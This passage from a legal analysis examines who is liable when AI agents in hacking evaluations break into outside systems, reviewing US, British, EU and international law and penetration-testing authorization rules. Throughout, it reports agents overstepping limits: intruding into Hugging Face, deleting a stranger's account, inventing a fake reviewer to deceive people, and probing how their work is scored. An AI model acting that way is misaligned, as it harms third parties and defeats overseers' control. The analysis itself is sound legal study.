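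The evidence about the agents' aims supports Ohm's comparison. Under Ward and colleagues' functional definition of intent, the agents intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Above the Law also favours a functional view of intent and describes the models as plainly trying to get into them.

An argument that treats the agent as an employee changes the fact in dispute. An employee can commit a crime, and the company's guilt derives from the employee's. If an agent is a tool, it cannot commit the offence, so there is no guilt to attribute to the company. At the hearing in the Perplexity case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" according to Stockopedia. The court did not have to answer, but even if an agent can have intent, that intent does not necessarily belong to anyone else. Since the rule of lenity also favours the defendant, the employee argument would probably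 fail in court, although it may persuade legislators that the law has a gap.

### Recklessness in running the test

Cohen and colleagues rely on what people at the company did. They argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task, switch off its safeguards and leave it some connection to the outside world. They add that section 1030(a)(5)(B) already has a recklessness standard. They cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which owners sued over a remote software update that had damaged their cars. A federal court allowed the claim to proceed although the damage was unintended.

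More facts have since become available for this argument. OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the company's package service, and they resumed testing two days later. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* counts the May paper on ExploitGym as a further warning. Alston & Bird list ignored warnings and disabled safety controls among the facts that could affect a court's view of intent.

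Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization and then *recklessly* causes damage. Recklessness about the access itself is not enough, and the Senate committee specifically meant to leave out careless access. *Bowen* does not show otherwise, because Porsche meant to send its update to those cars, so the disputed access was intentional, as in *Morris*. A civil suit has the same problem, because section 1030(g) requires a violation of the Act and does not lower the standard for proving one.

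A prosecutor might instead argue that the company was willfully blind. Under this doctrine, which Alston & Bird discuss, courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court requires that the person believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, and it has distinguished this from recklessness. OpenAI's published account describes staff who investigated the warnings but failed to connect them, which may be poor work but isn't deliberate avoidance. Evidence that somebody had avoided asking about the package service before the restart would make the argument much stronger.

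Repetition might also establish knowledge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. The numbers from Anthropic's search give this some force. Claude broke into outside systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Suppose Anthropic repeated those runs without changing anything, and each had the same independent chance of a break-in. It would expect six more, and the probability of at least one would be

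1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^141,006 ≈ 99.8%.

The assumption of independence favors the argument, since four of the six runs hit the same company. Even so, a developer in that position would have little reason to be surprised by another intrusion.

Even so, a company can be almost sure that some run will go wrong without intending it, just as a large carmaker can be nearly certain that somebody will die in one of its cars this year without intending the death. The Act requires intentional access, and Congress chose that word over "knowingly" to narrow the offence. Kajunju's point may matter more in a negligence suit, where it would be enough that the company should have expected the intrusion.

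### Intent to enter some computer

The third argument starts from the testers' intent. They told their agents to break into computers, and the agents did. If a gunman fires at one person and hits another, courts transfer his intent from the first to the second, and he is guilty of an intentional shooting. *Morris* seems to support a similar transfer, since Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's machines in general and never picked them individually.

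However, a court can transfer only a guilty intent. The gunman meant to shoot somebody, whereas a person who fires at a target on their own shooting range and hits a passer-by may have been careless but did not intend to shoot anyone. OpenAI meant to break into machines it owned, which is lawful. The Senate report on the 1986 changes described the intent Congress had in mind as an intent to enter, without proper authorization, files or data "belonging to another".

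This objection depends on what the tester wanted. If a tester told an agent to get a foothold on any outside machine it could find, the case would be very close to *Morris*. A tester who only left internet access open, as AISI did, would not have the same intent, because an agent can use the internet to download tools without breaking into anything. Claude Mythos 5's package on PyPI also resembles the worm because it could run on the machine of anyone who installed it. But the model chose that method rather than the tester, whereas Morris chose his method himself.

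The name-matching cases come closest to a transfer of intent, because the tester asked the agent to attack a company of that name. But the tester believed that the company was fictional and that the machines were part of the exercise. The intent requirement was meant in part to excuse honest mistakes about who owns a machine.

### Proposals for agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention may leave the people who use these programs free of liability. They propose applying objective standards instead. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require reasonable care or impose strict liability. These standards would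 apply to the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the program.

Ayres and Balkin reason that the law often requires proof of intent in order to protect human freedom. A rule that punished every mistake would frighten people out of lawful activities such as reporting the news, but a program has no such freedom to protect. Under their approach, courts would compare what happened with what a reasonable person would have expected, which would also avoid much of the argument over whether an agent's behaviour amounts to intention.

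The approach works less well in a criminal case, because the defendants would be people or companies, and people can lose their freedom. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because that could relieve prosecutors of proving intent. Congress could write a new offence based on carelessness, but a court could not easily read one into the present Act.

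Kerr had long argued that someone given another person's password is authorized only while acting as that person's agent. Similarly, someone who borrows your house key to feed your pets has permission to enter for that purpose. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applies this idea to Perplexity.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) develops a similar rule. Zefang Wu, a former corporate lawyer, thinks the Ninth Circuit relied too much on where the software ran, since many agents now run on their developers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts should presume that the developer shares the user's authorization. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had used the access for its own ends, such as collecting data for another product.

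This would protect a shopping agent, but it would do little to protect a developer whose test goes wrong. An agent can inherit only its user's permissions, and OpenAI had no permission to enter Hugging Face's production system. The answer to Wu's question about errands would also count slightly against OpenAI, because the agents were taking OpenAI's test.

Wu's rule also leaves a gap when an agent pursues the right goal by the wrong means. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. It was pursuing the user's goal throughout, and nothing suggests that the developer had a purpose of its own. But the user had no right to remove other customers, so he could not give the agent that right. If he also did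 not expect the hack, it's hard to say who intentionally accessed the system without authorization.

### Negligence and strict liability

A victim can sue for negligence under state law without proving that anyone intended an intrusion, and the agent's state of mind hardly matters. The victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates.

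American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

B < P × L

If, for illustration, a hacking test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an intrusion that would cost its victim $200,000, the expected loss is $20 per run. A tester should take any precaution that prevents the intrusion for less than $20 per run. OpenAI's decision not to run its existing monitors on these tests would therefore be important in such a suit, because it had already paid to develop them and the burden of running them was probably small.

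OpenAI could reply that other developers also tested models without filters. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof, because an entire industry can be careless. The defence also does not cover the missing monitors or the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

The more serious obstacle is that in many states a careless defendant need not pay for financial losses if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The costs of replacing passwords and hiring investigators may fall into this category. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A break-in with stolen credentials seems to be a clear example of such behavior.

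Ramakrishnan would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. If a new kettle explodes in normal use, a jury may infer that it was defective even if nobody can identify the fault. A similar rule would help a small company that could not afford to search a developer's training records for the cause of an intrusion. Hugging Face would need it less, because OpenAI has published so much about what went wrong.

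A developer may gain little by blaming the model. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law that generally prevents defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability solely because an AI acted autonomously. The law does not establish fault, so a victim suing for negligence would still have to show what the developer should have done differently.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. According to Axios, a core dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs on this list because no precaution can fully remove its risk to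 digital infrastructure, and uses OpenAI's test as its main example. Under its proposal, a court might hold the company hosting a model and the company using it each responsible for the whole loss, so the victim would not have to work out which was at fault.

OpenAI's test may not be the best example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts usually reserve that category for activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully, and they usually have physical harm in mind. The published record suggests that ordinary care, such as running the monitors or keeping the tests suspended after 5 July, might well have prevented the intrusion. That evidence would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but it would also let OpenAI argue that testing hacking agents is not abnormally dangerous when done properly.

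## British, European and international law

A British prosecutor would have the same trouble with a tester's intent as an American one. The word "attack" does not appear in any of the offences in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which is still Britain's main hacking law. Every offence in the Act that could apply to an intruder requires the offender to know that they lack permission.

### What sections 1 and 3 require

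Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, if that access would be unauthorized and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under section 17, as quoted in Cyber Policy Portal's copy of the Act, access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control that access and no consent from anyone who does.

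Prosecutors in England and Wales do not have to prove harm, or even that the intruder got in. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, explains that the computer performing the function required for the offence can be the offender's own. A person who knowingly offered malicious code to a public software project, as AISI's agent did, would probably be guilty even though the maintainer refused it. The broadest American offence, by contrast, is complete only when the intruder obtains information.

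The CPS says "mere recklessness is not sufficient" for the mental element of section 1. In *Allison*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employee with permission to see some client accounts could commit the offence by opening others. The CPS takes this to mean that such an employee is guilty only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of that permission. AISI had not told its agents how they could use the internet, but this seems a weaker excuse because AISI, unlike the employer in *Allison*, did not control the systems in question and had no power to permit entry into them.

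Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that might impair a computer and carries up to ten years in prison. The offender must know the act is unauthorized and must either intend the impairment or be reckless about it. Impairment includes hindering access to data, even temporarily.

In the earlier example, a human intruder who guessed the accounting firm's password would commit the section 1 offence but probably not the section 3 offence, because copying a file does not impair anything. Someone who knowingly deleted a stranger's account, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test, could be guilty of both. The courts have also read section 3 broadly. In *Zezev and Yarimaka*, which the CPS cites, the court held that making a computer record a false source for a message impairs the reliability of the computer's data. That reasoning might extend to AISI's agent posing as an independent reviewer, although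 the agent used its own account.

### When the intruder is a tester's agent

Under the British Computer Misuse Act, as under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, testers who intend an agent to enter their own practice machine intend only authorized access. Under section 1(2) of the British Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, but this provision is meant to cover hackers who break in without knowing what they will find. The intended access must still be unauthorized, and the person must know that it is.

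Section 3 seems more likely to apply because it mentions recklessness and its definition of "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", which could describe starting an agent. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the phrase may cover autonomous agents, but argues that the recklessness concerns the damage done by an act that someone knowingly takes against a computer. Section 3 would then not seem to cover someone who did not know that any act against an outsider's computer would happen. The wording supports this reading, since section 3 requires knowledge "at the time when he does the act".

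A tester who discovers that an agent is inside a stranger's system and lets it continue would be in a worse position. The tester would then know that the access is unauthorized, and a prosecutor could argue that the tester is causing each further command. OpenAI's published account does not describe anyone doing this while the agents were inside Hugging Face. The earlier takeover of the package service would not be such a case, because OpenAI owned the service.

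The Act also requires a significant link with Britain, such as an accused person or a target computer there. AISI's tests have such a link, but the intrusion into Hugging Face may not, since both companies are American.

### The argued gap

In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether the criminal law should punish someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful hacking system. The firm sees a potential gap in the Act, which Parliament wrote long before anyone considered such systems.

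The Act's other offences do not fill the gap. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers serious damage such as disrupting health services or the supply of energy, and carries a maximum sentence of life, but it too requires the offender to know that the act is unauthorized. If a test agent entered a hospital's network and shut it down, a tester who did not know that it was acting without authorization would not be guilty of this offence either, however careless the test. If a patient died, prosecutors might charge gross negligence manslaughter, but that offence would not cover an intrusion that only cost people money.

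Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program while believing it is likely to be used in a hacking offence. This could apply to a developer who supplies a model to criminals. It fits poorly when an agent strays from its instructions, because unless someone has the required knowledge, there is no hacking offence for the program to assist.

Whether the gap needs a new crime depends partly on what victims can already recover. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers how an English court would treat a domestic version of the Hugging Face case. It suggests that OpenAI might not have been negligent if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident, though a later escape would be easier to foresee. This is generous to OpenAI, whose staff already knew of one takeover of the same service. A victim could also sue for trespass to goods, which covers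 interference with another person's property. In 2026 the High Court found Saudi Arabia liable on this basis for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. No English case has yet decided whether an unintended entry would also be trespass to goods.

The blog's other comparison is with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through forgotten shafts. The owner was liable even though he did not know the shafts led there, because he had collected something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". Those words fit an escaped hacking agent well, but later courts have confined the rule to isolated escapes from land and required that the type of harm be foreseeable. According to the blog, judges are unlikely to extend the rule while negligence can deal with most incidents. Even an extended rule would fit OpenAI's case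 better than AISI's, because AISI deliberately opened the connection its agents used.

HSF Kramer also raises the possibility of vicarious liability, which can hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer did not know about it. No court has yet extended this doctrine to AI agents, but doing so would avoid most arguments about what the tester knew.

### Reform of the Act

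The reforms under discussion would mainly narrow the Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report weaknesses. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents supporters of a broad defence, records that Members of Parliament proposed changes in February 2026 but withdrew them after ministers gave assurances. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's planned laws, put the reform in a National Security Bill. In July the campaign reported that the bill was still "forthcoming" (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*).

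The planned defence is narrow, according to people briefed on it who spoke to The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. About 300people currently meet the nationality and accreditation requirements, or 0.4% of the sector's skilled workers. The proposals did not address whether a test run by an AI agent would count.

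On those terms, the defence would barely help the testers in this dispute. Their agents exploit weaknesses as well as find them, and a tester who launches an agent is hardly testing in person. A tester who did not know about the intrusion would not need the defence, because the offence already requires knowledge. Reckless release would have to be a separate offence and, unlike the defence, it would increase the liability of people who run security tests.

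The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced work on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents and how to identify near misses. A week later, ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help the government learn how AI security incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Neither announcement proposes making it a crime to release an agent recklessly.

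### The Budapest Convention and the EU directive

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on computer crime, also requires its members, including Britain and the United States, to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and "without right". The phrase excludes access with consent or another legal justification, such as a police search. Countries may add conditions, for example that the intruder broke through a security measure or had a dishonest purpose.

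The treaty's official explanatory report says that access with the owner's permission, including for testing, is not "without right". Article 6 of the treaty, which deals with hacking tools, excludes tools made for purposes such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A developer can therefore build a hacking agent and try it on its own machines without committing these offences. Neither text authorizes the agent to access somebody else's machine. If it does so, the developer's best argument is that the access was not intentional.

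The European Union's equivalent law is Directive 2013/40/EU, "on attacks against information systems". Its articles define the crimes as illegal access, interference with systems or data, and interception. Each must be intentional and without right. Illegal access must also involve infringing a security measure, and member states need not punish minor cases. Someone who deliberately broke into a protected server and only read a file could therefore commit a crime under the directive without malice or damage.

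The security-measure condition would distinguish between some of the 2026 events. Hugging Face's production servers were protected, but the application on Modal required no password, so entering it might fall outside the directive's minimum. Countries can go further in their own laws.

The directive's preamble comes close to describing the mistaken tester. It excludes people who act without criminal intent, such as someone who does not know that access was unauthorized or someone whom a company has assigned to test its security. Volunteers who look for weaknesses uninvited are in a less secure legal position. In Germany, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a computing society, has called for reform and better treatment of these volunteers in *Zeit zu handeln*.

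Under both the treaty and the directive, a company can also be liable for a crime that poor supervision made possible, but only if someone under its authority committed one of the listed crimes for its benefit. The treaty specifies a natural person, meaning a human being, and the directive's wording is "a person under its authority". OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test, which could count as poor supervision. But if the only intruder was an agent, there is no underlying crime for the lack of supervision to have allowed.

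### "Armed attack"

Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may lawfully use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and distinguished such an attack from a border incident by its "scale and effects".

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, applies this test to computer operations. An operation that killed many people or destroyed a power station could qualify, but stealing data or briefly interrupting a non-essential service would not. The intrusions of 2026 fall far below the threshold, since the published accounts report no injuries or physical damage.

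Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be intentional. Most of the Tallinn experts thought only scale and effects mattered. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court asked whether Iran had aimed its mines and missiles specifically at the United States. If the experts are right, an "armed attack" is almost the reverse of an "attack" under the EU directive, which requires intent but no damage.

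### If a state's own agents did the same

An intrusion by a private company does not normally count as an act of its country. The United States would be responsible for OpenAI's agents only in special circumstances, such as if it had directed them. AISI is different because it is part of the British government. AISI wrote of "unsanctioned agent behaviour", but the law firm Pinsent Masons headlined its news report *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. If another country used the phrase "cyber attacks" about a British government body, it could sound like an accusation against Britain.

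AISI could not clear Britain of responsibility by pointing out that nobody had authorised the behaviour. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs acting in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A claims commission had applied the same principle in 1929, when it held Mexico responsible after two of its army officers demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did not pay. The officers had no orders to do so, but they had used their position as officers.

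The rule was written for people, and an AI agent is neither an official nor an institution, but that probably makes little difference. AISI's staff launched the agents on government machines for an official test, so the agents can be treated as equipment that a state organ was using. Britain could try to plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. The plea fails if the state assumed the risk. AISI has written that, with earlier models, it judged open internet access an acceptable trade-off, which would make it hard for Britain to argue that it had not assumed the risk.

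For a state to be responsible for an action attributed to it, the action must also break one of its international obligations. Countries disagree about whether intrusion alone does so. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, an operation below the level of force is unlawful mainly if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. France said in 2019 that a state's unauthorized penetration of French systems could violate French sovereignty, and in 2024 the African Union took the position that any unauthorized access by a state to systems on foreign territory is unlawful. The Tallinn experts accepted that sovereignty is a rule of international law, but looked for physical damage, loss of function or interference with government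 work before finding a violation. They could not agree about milder intrusions.

AISI's agents coerced no government and did no known harm. Under Britain's view there was no breach of international law, and there was probably none under the Tallinn criteria either. Under the strictest view, there might have been one breach, when an outsider ran the agent's code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Even then, the environment would have to have been on foreign territory, and the outsider had chosen to run suspicious code. Using false identities and breaching GitHub's terms of service are different kinds of wrong from a breach of international law.

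If AISI's agents had done to a French company what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the disagreement would matter. France could say that Britain had violated its sovereignty, and Britain could accept responsibility for the agents but deny that it had broken any rule. A state that breaches international law must stop the breach and repair the harm. AISI stopped its runs, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and contacted affected parties, but it did not describe any of these steps as a legal duty.

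### What each body of law treats as decisive

| Body of law | Authorization | Autonomy | Intent or knowledge | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Essential | No separate rule | Must intend access and know it is unauthorized | Not required |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Essential | "Causing an act to be done" may cover agents | Must know the act is unauthorized; recklessness is enough for the impairment | Intended or risked, but need not happen |
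| English negligence law | Secondary | Affects what the tester could foresee | Not required | Essential |
| Budapest Convention and EU directive, illegal access | Essential | No separate rule | Must be intentional | Not required, though the directive lets states exempt minor cases |
| Armed attack | Consent would prevent a claim | No separate rule | Disputed | Decisive, by scale and effects |
| State responsibility | The injured state's consent can excuse; exceeding orders does not | Makes little difference | Depends on the obligation | Depends on the obligation; disputed for sovereignty |

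No rule in these rows requires the agent to have acted autonomously, but autonomy matters more to criminal liability than to state responsibility. A prosecutor must connect the entry with what a person knew, which becomes harder with every step the agent chose for itself. A state is responsible for what its organs do even when they disobey instructions, so Britain would gain little by showing that AISI's agent had acted on its own.

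## Authorization rules for hired testers and security researchers

Hired security testers lawfully break into computers through penetration tests, simulated break-ins that a system's owner commissions to find its weaknesses. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that such a test often involves "launching real attacks on real systems and data". It calls one of the test's four phases "attack". For these testers, the word describes a technique and implies nothing about malice or permission. A tester may type the same commands as a criminal, but has the owner's consent.

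### What the owner signs

The client and the testers agree in advance on rules of engagement, a document that permits acts the client's policies normally forbid. NIST's template has places for the addresses of the target systems, an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone, the permitted and prohibited methods, the testing hours, the people to contact, and the conditions for halting and resuming the test. The leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign the document.

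NIST says prohibitions should leave "no room for interpretation". If a question about scope comes up during the test, the testers should discuss it with the client's contact. They need specific permission to depart from the plan, normally in writing. The document also lists the addresses of the testers' machines, so that the client's staff can tell the test from a real intrusion.

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a professional standard written by experienced testers, requires the client to sign a "Permission to Test" document before any test begins. Getting into a system does not by itself authorize further steps, so testers ask beforehand whether to try for administrator rights or attack the stored passwords. The client must also approve in writing any false story the testers will tell its staff. Testers should not open or download certain data at all. To prove that they reached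 a database, for example, they can take a screenshot of its structure instead of copying anyone's records.

### When the client cannot give permission

Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier example hires a tester, and the firm keeps its files on a rented server that also holds a dentist's patient records. The firm can let the tester read the firm's files, but it cannot consent to an attack on the server that might expose the dentist's records. PTES warns that clients "do not speak for their third party providers", and NIST says that the owner of an outside network usually has to consent in writing too.

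Testers also have to check that the client owns each address on the list, because a wrong one could belong to someone else, such as a hospital. PTES acknowledges that some clients provide only the organization's name and expect testers to find its systems themselves, as a criminal would. This makes the test more realistic, but PTES gives priority to the legal risk and tells testers to confirm ownership before attacking.

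Two testers went to jail in Iowa after a dispute over who could consent to their work. The state's court administration had hired their firm, Coalfire Labs, to test the security of its computers and buildings. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, the testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), write that the client had authorized physical tests at five locations. On 11 September 2019, officers caught them breaking into one of the five, the Dallas County courthouse. Their lawyer, Marty Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, had them arrested anyway. He maintained that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to permit a break-in there.

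Bail was $100,000, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case on 30 January 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the arrests to "a miscommunication" between local law enforcement and the state's judicial branch. Calling the sheriff beforehand might well have prevented the arrests, but it would also have revealed a disagreement about who controlled the building, which better communication alone could not have resolved.

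The testers sued, and on 21 January 2026 the county and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000 in return for dropping the suit. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. It vindicates them in practice, but it does not decide whether the state could consent on the county's behalf. Their contract was genuine, but it does not resolve that question either, because it proved only that the state had given permission.

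### What testers do when they leave scope

Even careful testers can end up on the wrong system, perhaps because an address has changed owners since the client supplied it. NIST recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as an incident and whom to call. When an incident happens, the testers should normally stop until the client has dealt with it and approved a restart, although they can often continue on systems it did not affect.

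Testers should log each step, recording the time, the tester's name, the addresses of the source and target machines, the tool and the command. The log lets the client distinguish the testers' actions from those of a real intruder active at the same time. If the system belongs to a stranger, the tester can also use the log to show its owner exactly what happened. The tester should keep the log but not copies of the stranger's data.

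A tester who accidentally enters a system outside the engagement has to tell its owner quickly. PTES recommends an emergency list with two technical contacts at every target organization and two ways of reaching each person at any hour. The outside owner's staff will not be on that list, so the tester has to find them. Until the tester reaches them, the owner has no good way to tell the mistake from an attack and has to respond as if it were an attack.

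### Protection without a contract

Many security researchers look for flaws without being hired. Some take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its systems. Companies often offer researchers a safe harbor, a public promise to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* provides standard wording for companies that run bounties on its platform. HackerOne thinks the protection should apply even before the researcher submits a report, and that a company should not be able to withdraw it retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith. Adopting a safe harbor does not expand a bounty's scope, which still depends on which systems the company has listed.

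Researchers who study AI systems had less protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discouraged independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a second safe harbor for research on how AI models behave, including attempts to bypass their safety measures. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service and supports them if third parties bring claims over authorized research.

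The newer safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so it protects someone who tests an AI agent but not someone whose agent breaks into another organization. If a researcher tricks a company's agent into entering a bank's network, the company may have authorized the research on its agent, but the bank hasn't authorized any of it.

Safe harbors also deal mainly with hacking law. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, describes a July case in which a federal judge ordered a security firm to take down its published research on an iPhone flaw. The plaintiff relied on trade-secret and contract law, which safe harbors do not usually cover.

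### The Justice Department's definition of good faith

Federal prosecutors have had a similar policy since May 2022. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act section of the Department of Justice's manual (*9-48.000*) directs them to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so. The current text is still dated 2022.

To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn primarily to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it said that looking for flaws in devices in order to extort their owners is not in good faith, even if the person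 calls it "research".

The definition does not mention the owner's consent, so it could cover someone who enters a system uninvited to find a flaw, takes care not to hurt anyone and reports the flaw. That is much broader than the protection a contract gives. HackerOne and IBM (2025) use almost the same definition, though IBM adds that the work must also avoid harm to IBM.

The policy is only guidance for prosecutors, however, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It also has no effect on civil claims under the Act (legal commentary on JD Supra, 2022), so a system's owner can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors decline to charge.

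### The instructions in the 2026 tests

A developer that builds a practice network can authorize an agent to attack it, because it owns the network. This makes consent effortless but removes a useful check. In an ordinary penetration test, someone who works for the target has to read the list of addresses before signing, and would probably notice one that wasn't theirs. In Irregular's exercises, the fictional company had no staff who could notice that its web address belonged to a real business.

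The table compares ordinary rules of engagement with what the testers have disclosed.

| Part of the rules | Ordinary penetration test | The 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written, from whoever controls each target | Testers controlled the practice machines; no outsider consented |
| Targets | Listed by address, with ownership checked | Listed in some tests, but Irregular missed a fictional name that matched a real address |
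| Exclusions | Listed by address and preferably by name | AISI named several; Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Methods | Permitted and prohibited acts spelled out | OpenAI allowed one specified flaw; AISI did not rule out deceiving people |
| Questions about scope | Testers ask a named contact | One OpenAI agent accepted another agent's "GO" |
| Stopping | Conditions agreed in advance | OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert; in one Anthropic test, the command to quit failed |

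By these standards, OpenAI's instructions on method were quite strict. Its larger failure was letting the evaluation continue on 27 June. A written rule that any scanning of OpenAI's own network ends the run would have required staff to stop the evaluation that day.

Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access was mostly a failure of coordination. Under NIST's template, both sides describe the place and equipment the test will run from. If Anthropic and Irregular had both signed a description that included the internet connection, one of them would probably have noticed the mistake.

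AISI did not specifically instruct its agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). For human testers this might have been a minor omission, because under PTES they need written approval for each false story and should be very careful about anything the scope doesn't explicitly cover. A professional therefore shouldn't treat the lack of a ban as permission. Claude Mythos 5 invented a reviewer, so evaluators cannot count on an agent to follow the same convention.

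Human testers also risk losing their jobs or going to prison if they exceed the limits. De Mercurio and Wynn went to jail even though they had a contract. An agent faces no comparable penalty, and the people who run it may take weeks to find out what it did, so the same written rules protect third parties less from an agent than from a person.

### Whether a good purpose excuses an agent that strays

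Evaluators could reasonably ask for some leniency. They test models to find dangerous abilities before criminals exploit them, and much of what is known about the 2026 intrusions comes from their own disclosures. If every disclosure led to a prosecution, some developers would stop looking for these problems.

The Department of Justice's definition of good-faith research fits these events poorly. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skills, and most of its agents were trying to find out how their work would be scored. Neither was looking for flaws in Hugging Face's systems so that someone could fix them. The intrusion exposed weaknesses there, but Hugging Face discovered the intruder and paid for the repairs itself.

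OpenAI can cite its sandbox as evidence that it designed the test to avoid harm, but it ran the test without its monitors, which weakens that argument. AISI would find this harder to argue because it deliberately gave agents with hacking skills an open connection and had no monitoring built to watch them as they worked.

The evaluators have a better defence under the policy's knowledge requirement, because nobody has shown that they knew where their agents had gone. This defence depends on what the evaluators knew, regardless of whether the test had a worthy purpose.

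Safe harbors add little, because they assume that a researcher will come forward. *Policy Pulse* argues that the intrusion undermines this assumption, since no one with an identity and a stated intent reported it. It also argues that the usual question, whether the person was authorized to test the system, "has no correct answer" when an agent was authorized to test a different one. But the answer seems to be no, just as it would be for a human tester who attacked the wrong company. The real difficulty is that the operator may not know there is anything to report.

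An evaluator's good faith should count for a lot in deciding whether to punish the evaluator, but for very little in deciding who pays for the repairs. PTES recommends that clients agree not to hold testers liable for crashes, while NIST suggests asking outside testers to accept some of the risk of damage. A client can choose between these arrangements when it negotiates the contract. Hugging Face had no contract to negotiate, and its costs would have been the same whether the intruder came from a safety test or a criminal gang.

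### What evaluators have changed

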